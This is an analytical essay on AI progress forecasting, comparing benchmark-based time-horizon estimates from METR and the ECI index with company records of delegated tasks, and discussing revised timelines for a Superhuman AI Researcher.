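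The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% at the benchmark's launch in July 2025 to 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The odds of a correct answer rose nearly 800-fold in those 14 months. Early scores on a hard test give little warning of such a climb, because the bottom of an S-curve is nearly flat. METR also says that it and most other benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. Rapid progress on new benchmarks therefore partly reflects how developers choose tasks, and tasks that seem likely to stay out of reach for longer rarely become benchmarks.

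Forecasters have reacted strongly to the recent, unexpected acceleration in AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their main reason is METR's estimate for Anthropic, which implies that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast and puts events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi reports that Lifland's median had been about 2030, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given the observed acceleration about a 4% chance.

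Zvi thinks the group moved in the right direction but late, and puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Changing a median by three years is reasonable when progress might speed up further progress, since a small difference in the current rate then moves the date a lot. But METR's interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3, and nostalgebraist's explanation would make the speed-up a one-time gain. Because the date depends so much on one estimate, it could move back just as quickly.

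### Naam's comparison with company data

Naam argues that all these forecasts measure the wrong thing. A common rule of thumb converts benchmark scores into time horizons by treating every five ECI points as a doubling of the horizon at 80% success. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam compares such figures with records of what staff ask AI to do. At 80% success, tasks lasted about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The estimates from ECI scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

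Part of the gap comes from measuring different people's time. METR times a skilled newcomer, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. If company figures reflect experts' time, the gap shrinks from a factor of 33 to only three or four. Naam knows about this difference and says that forecasters do too.

Impossible tasks also shorten the 80% horizon. Suppose 10% of tasks are too vague for anyone to complete. To succeed at 80% overall, a model must succeed at 89% of the others, which means odds of 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. On METR's curve with $\beta = 1$, that halves the 80% horizon but shortens the 50% horizon by only a fifth. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, so impossible tasks can explain the remaining gap only if that adjustment was too small.

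A fixed 33-fold gap would also only push the forecast dates back by five doublings, or about a year and a half at the recent pace of METR's trend. Naam accepts this arithmetic, so the argument depends on the finding that real-world horizons are growing more slowly than benchmark horizons.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' unaided success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, a 2.9-fold increase in the odds of success. With $\beta = 1$, the 50% horizon would also have grown 2.9-fold in those seven months, doubling every four to five months, which is close to METR's trend. OpenAI's records therefore show slow growth at 80% success from June to October, but fairly fast growth on longer tasks from March to October. Both can be true if agents are getting better at hard tasks but still fail a persistent share of easy ones.

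Those failures matter most to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, so Naam's measure is better for them. Someone who can check results and discard bad ones gains more from the progress on long tasks. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users, so an average can change when staff change what they delegate. OpenAI could separate that effect from real improvement by giving each new model the same sample of March tasks.
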